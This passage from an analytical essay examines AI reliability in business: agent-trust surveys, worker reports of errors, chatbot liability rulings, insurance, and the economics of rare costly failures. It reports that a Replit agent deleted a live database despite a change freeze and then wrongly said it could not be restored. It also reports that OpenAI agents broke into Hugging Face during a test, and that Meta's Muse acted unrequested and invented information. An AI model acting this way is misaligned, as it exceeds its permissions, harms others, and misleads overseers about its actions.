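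### Blaming the data

Many reports attribute failures to something other than the model. *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* (Hale, 2026) covers a report, apparently from the data-integration software vendor Boomi, that warns against rushed deployments. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) covers another, which found that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) looks at banks, utilities and manufacturers and concludes that getting agents into production often depends on cleaning up data and documenting processes. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

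Survey sponsors seem to find the problems their own products address. Cleanlab, which sells tools for catching AI errors, called reliability the weakest layer in *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) and reported that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their monitoring and evaluation tools.

Bad data is itself a cause of unreliability, though. If an agent reads last year's price list, it gives the customer the wrong price however well the model reasons, and a better model wouldn't fix the error. Such failures may also be easier to foresee, since a company often knows which of its records are a mess. Unclear goals are a more basic problem, because a company can't compare a success rate with a threshold until someone has decided what a good output looks like.

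Surveys are more reliable when they ask what companies allow agents to do. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders, with sponsorship from the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services (Fortune, 2025). Of these leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. Similarly, agent builders told Pan and colleagues that they mostly keep runs short and have people check the results.

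### From 75% to 56% in a month

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers about whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into live use after automated checks but without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

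Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The July survey had 108 respondents and the August survey had 140, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). If about 84% of respondents used agents in July, as in August, the comparison is between roughly 90 people in July and 118 in August. For random samples of those sizes, a 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 6 to 32 percentage points.

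However, these samples weren't random, and different readers volunteered each month. One difference Plumb considers is that final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in July, at 88%. If nobody had changed their mind, the larger proportion of decision-makers would have raised the overall share to about 77%. Instead, the share among decision-makers fell to 61%.

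The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August survey probably reached a rather different set of companies.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports the results of the June survey, which had 157 respondents. The table compares the June and August results as shares of all respondents, including those that don't use agents.

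| Unreviewed changes by agents | June | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already allow them in low-risk cases | 34% | 27% |
| Plan to within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The share of companies that already allowed unreviewed changes fell by 7 points, which could easily be chance. The share planning to allow them fell by 13 points. Companies can drop a plan faster than they can undo a working release process, so a real change of attitude within a month or two is plausible. A change in which readers answered the survey would produce the same pattern. Surveying the same companies each time would distinguish between these explanations.

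### What workers say

Workers see more of the errors than executives do. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview in December 2025. Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and sorted their answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%.

People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. The question was also about ways AI could develop that would go against their values, which prompts people to think about the future. When Claude searched whole interviews instead, it found that 37% of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 29% had seen it happen. The difference between 26.7% and 37% comes entirely from how Anthropic sorted the same conversations.

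Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report actual benefits to their decisions. The study included only active users who had already found some value in AI, so it left out people who had given up because of the mistakes.

Half of the people interviewed mentioned saving time. Another 18% mentioned time savings that turned out not to be real, in some cases because checking the output used up the time saved. Nearly all of that 18% spoke from experience.

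Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", a word they popularised in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025 for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. Of those surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and recipients estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 with 41% affected.

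Workslop is an uncaught error that a colleague has to deal with. The $9 million figure is a rough guess because recipients had to judge whether AI had produced the work, and an annoyed colleague may blame AI for any bad memo. The survey also didn't measure how much time people lost to bad memos before AI.

In January 2026 Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, published a survey of 3,200 people in which employees reported losing about 37% of the time AI saved them to correcting, verifying and rewriting its output. At that rate, someone who saves ten hours is still more than six hours ahead. That gain is doubtful mainly because workers are poor judges of both the time AI saves and the time they spend fixing its output, as the programmers in METR's first trial were.

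### Failures without a denominator

Most companies couldn't give an error rate if asked for one in a survey. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% monitored only whether their agents were running, for example by tracking speed, cost and error messages. This monitoring can miss confident wrong answers, which produce no error message. Only 23% had automated checks on whether the answers were right.

In August, 61% of surveyed companies that test agents before release said that at least one agent had passed the tests and then caused a problem for customers within the past year. The June figure was 50%, or about 54% excluding companies that ran no tests. These results agree with Ahuja's finding that many tools that pass a demonstration fail a stricter test, but they show almost nothing about how often agents err. An agent with a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 customer conversations a year has a 63% chance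 of at least one failure, the same as an agent with a 9.5% error rate over ten conversations.

The reasons companies give for cancelling projects are just as hard to interpret. A company may cite "unclear business value" because the system made so many errors that the hours staff spent checking its output cancelled out the savings, or because the system was accurate but nobody needed it. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask companies to check a random sample of 200 outputs and report how many were wrong and how long the checking took.

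## Incidents, liability and damage to a company's name

An error rate counts every failure equally, but most failures do a company almost no harm and a few do a great deal. A customer who gets a muddled answer about opening hours will ask again, but a wrong answer about a refund may lead to a lawsuit.

Suppose a support chatbot handles 100,000 chats a year and saves $4 on each, or $400,000 in total. If one chat in 10,000 goes badly wrong and costs the company $50,000 in compensation, legal fees and lost business, the ten failures a year cost $500,000. The company loses $100,000 a year even though 99.99% of chats avoid serious failure.

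| Serious failures | Number per 100,000 chats | Cost | Yearly result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $5,000,000 | $4,600,000 loss |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $500,000 | $100,000 loss |
| 1 in 12,500 | 8 | $400,000 | break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $350,000 gain |

A much less accurate chatbot could be the better buy. If it got 10% of answers wrong, but each wrong answer cost only $5 because the customer asked again, its errors would cost $50,000 a year and the company would come out $350,000 ahead.

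Salesforce's *Measuring Unpredictable AI* calls this the "Success Rate Trap", in which a company celebrates 97% accuracy and never asks what kinds of wrong answers make up the other 3%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their separate safety score multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This score still understates very uneven losses, because it counts a severe violation as only four minor ones. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. In the chatbot example, a serious failure costs as much as 10,000 ordinary ones.

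A pilot of 1,000 chats would probably miss the problem, because the chance of seeing no serious failure is about 90%. The company would then record a saving of $4,000. To be 95% confident that the rate of serious failures is below the break-even point of 1 in 12,500, the company would need about 37,500 chats in a row without one, or four and a half months of its normal traffic.

Rarer and larger losses take even longer to show up. If the chatbot failed once per 100,000 chats and each failure cost $500,000, the average yearly loss would still be $100,000. But about 37% of years would have no failure, and in those years the company would book the full $400,000 as savings.

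Making the worst failures less costly can therefore help more than raising the success rate. If requiring approval before irreversible actions cut the cost of a serious failure from $50,000 to $5,000, the original chatbot would gain the company $350,000 a year (less the cost of the approvals), even if it made just as many errors.

The weak point in this argument is the $50,000, which is an invented figure. The direct costs in well-documented incidents are mostly smaller.

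### Who paid for some well-known failures

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid about C$1,600 for two flights and applied for the discount within the week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 difference in fares plus interest and fees.

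PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes such answers as confabulations, meaning plausible inventions that fill a gap in a system's information. That description may be wrong for Air Canada's chatbot. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the replies were scripted, the airline had written the wrong rule into the script, and every passenger who asked about it would have received the same wrong answer.

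New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. Reporters found that it approved of illegal conduct, such as employers taking a cut of their workers' tips, landlords turning away tenants with housing vouchers and shops refusing cash. Any business owner who followed this advice risked breaking the law. The city then added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, so business owners still had to look up the rules themselves, which the chatbot was meant to spare them. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the new mayor called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city took it down in February 2026.

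In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told him that he could not restore the data, which was wrong, and he restored it. If he had believed the agent, its answer would have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, NDTV reported, and the company began separating test databases from live ones, as human programming teams have long done.

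In a similar failure in April 2026, a coding agent running in the code editor Cursor wiped another company's database in nine seconds, Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so only limits set beforehand could have prevented the deletion.

These agents acted without approval, but human review doesn't always prevent an embarrassing error. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the government on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review still stood. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, yet one of the world's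 largest accounting firms delivered the report without catching these errors.

Sometimes the victim has no contract with the company whose AI caused the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The PYMNTS article *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that in such cases the hacked company pays for the cleanup. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack.

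### Who answers for what a chatbot says

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

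The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. The case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked its chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment, although neither doctor has a specialist qualification in that field. In later answers, the chatbot gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

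Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify over its chatbot's false answers and won. The court rejected several defences that other companies might try. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. The court found that the company had set up the chatbot and could control it, as it showed by stopping the false answers with an added instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". Aesthetify also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own accurate texts. The court held the company responsible for its contractor's work, and for the false answers even if the texts were accurate.

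Aesthetify's last argument was that customers know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The judges knew of no evidence for this. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and said Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted.

Aesthetify has to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. It also faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. It could have avoided the lawsuit by paying the €260 and signing a binding promise when the letter arrived. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

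Neither decision depended on how often the chatbot was right. In Canada the standard was reasonable care, so a company with good test records might have had a defence. The German claim did not require the company to be at fault, so three false answers in one conversation were enough. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two decisions as a possible sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. A company whose chatbot is right 99.9% of the time would then owe the same for a false answer as one whose chatbot is right 80% of the time, though its chatbot would give fewer false answers.

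The Hamm court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a rule that required carelessness, because patients considering cosmetic surgery obviously ask about qualifications and the false answer was easy to block. Before launch, a company can apply this reasoning by listing the questions where a wrong answer would break the law or cost a customer money, and giving them fixed answers. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false statement with a leading question.

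Another German court applied similar reasoning to statements about third parties. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims, generated by its own AI, linking a publisher to scams. Google can appeal, according to DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026).

DLA Piper found no comparable American decision as of June 2026, but a 2025 California law, AB 316, already rules out the defense that failed in Canada and Germany. Companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

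When a chatbot can't help a customer, California will also require the business to try to connect that customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that planned to save money by letting customers wait longer for human staff will have to keep more staff.

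### Suppliers and insurers

A company that has compensated a customer may want its AI supplier to pay it back. The Hamm court decided only what Aesthetify owed, so any claim against its contractor depends on the contract between them.

Standard contracts give customers little protection. In 2025, the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic provided their models "as is", made customers responsible for evaluating the outputs, and generally capped the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over outputs. If the company in the chatbot example paid $50,000 a year for its model, such a cap would let it recover at most a tenth of its $500,000 in losses, even if it could show that the supplier was at fault. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

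Deloitte and Replit each refunded some or all of what the customer had paid, an amount not necessarily related to what the error cost.

Insurance could fill the gap, but some insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Most older liability policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover its errors by default. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the liability of directors.

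Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI failures. They can cover one company's large loss with other companies' premiums, but this works badly if thousands of clients use the same model and a faulty update affects them all in the same week.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up that assesses AI systems, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays when a tool performs worse than it did when first assessed, for example if a chatbot that was right 95% of the time drops to 85%. The customer therefore still bears the cost of the original 5% error rate, and a company that has never measured its chatbot's success rate has no baseline for a claim.

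Insurance also can't make a system profitable if its expected losses exceed its savings. If a chatbot causes one $500,000 loss a year on average and saves only $400,000 a year, an insurer has to charge more than $500,000 a year to cover it. A policy would protect the company from ruinous losses in a single year, and the company could use the quoted premium as an outside estimate of a risk that its pilot was too small to measure.

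### Whether customers blame the brand

Companies often worry more about their reputation than about paying compensation. The Markup (2024) reported that the New York official in charge of small business services mentioned the Air Canada case in a panel discussion and said the city could not lose that kind of trust "even one time". No chatbot or human adviser could meet that standard, but companies often apply it to their own reputations.

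Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

People who lose confidence in a tool don't necessarily blame the company that uses it. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi ran eight experiments on how consumers respond when a brand's error causes harm. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. They seemed to see an algorithm as having less of a mind, and so held it less responsible for the harm.

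People were less lenient when the algorithm had human features, learned from data, did a subjective task or interacted with the customer. A support chatbot that has a friendly name and runs on a language model meets most of these conditions, so its owner probably can't expect much leniency.

One failure may also damage trust in a company's other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that, in government services, people generalised more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. If customers of private companies react the same way, a bank chatbot that misquotes a fee might lead people to distrust the bank's fraud alerts as well, while a clerk who made the same mistake would mainly damage trust in themselves.

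These experiments measured what people thought or chose soon after learning of an error. They don't show how many customers leave, so a company can't use them to work out whether a failure costs it $500 or $50,000. A company could get a better estimate by finding past chats in which its chatbot gave a wrong answer, then comparing how much those customers bought over the next year with how much similar customers bought after getting a correct answer. It would have to match customers by the type of question they asked, because people with a billing dispute are more likely to leave whatever the chatbot tells them.

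### How common such failures are

Famous incidents are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, because reporters write about unusual cases. They don't report correct answers, and they rarely report ordinary wrong answers from call-centre staff. Air Canada's chatbot became known around the world over C$812, which the airline would have recovered after about 200 chats if each saved C$4.

People also cause serious failures. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a platform for storing code, accidentally deleted its production database, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data. The Replit incident, in which an AI agent deleted a live database, is evidence that companies should separate live data from experiments, whether people or agents run them. It would be evidence against agents in particular only if they deleted databases more often than engineers do, and nobody has published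 both rates.

According to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Accessed Private Apps* (2026), employees told Meta that Muse, its personal agent, had taken actions they didn't request, including a booking, and had given them made-up information. Whether this is alarming depends on how many tasks Muse did for them without trouble, which recent reports about Muse also leave out.

New York's chatbot is an exception because the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) includes accuracy figures for it. The agency that ran the chatbot reported that over 95% of its answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated the figure using the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also objected that the agency's figure left out answers the agency itself had marked as having room for improvement.

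The auditors and the agency disagreed even more about complaints. Users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button 70 times, with 50 of those clicks negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the agency put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is a sound estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong. Annoyed people are more likely to click, which makes 71% too high, and the agency's figure treats everyone who didn't click as satisfied.

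When the auditors tested the chatbot themselves, they asked the same question about business trash twice. It refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed reply the second. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The agency had recorded no inconsistent responses in its weekly report for August.

An audit like this can estimate the rate of ordinary errors, but serious failures are too rare to show up reliably in a random sample. A company can estimate their rate by testing risky questions separately. Suppose one chat in 100 concerns a customer's legal rights or a large refund, and the chatbot gets one in 100 of these badly wrong. The overall rate of serious failures is then 1 in 10,000, and a random sample of 1,000 past chats would have only about a 10% chance of including one. A test of 1,000 questions about rights and refunds would turn up about ten. Multiplying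 that 1% failure rate by the 1% of chats that raise such questions gives the overall rate of 1 in 10,000. The method covers only the failures that someone thought to test for, so it would have been more useful to Aesthetify than to Replit.

Self-driving cars can be compared fairly with human drivers because insurers record claims against both, and the claims can be counted per mile. Salesforce cites research by Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. A newer Waymo analysis, reported by Fortune in November 2026, covers more than 270 million miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes. Few companies have comparable figures for customer service, because they seldom grade what their own staff tell customers. Those that record their calls could grade a sample by the same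 rules they use for their chatbot.
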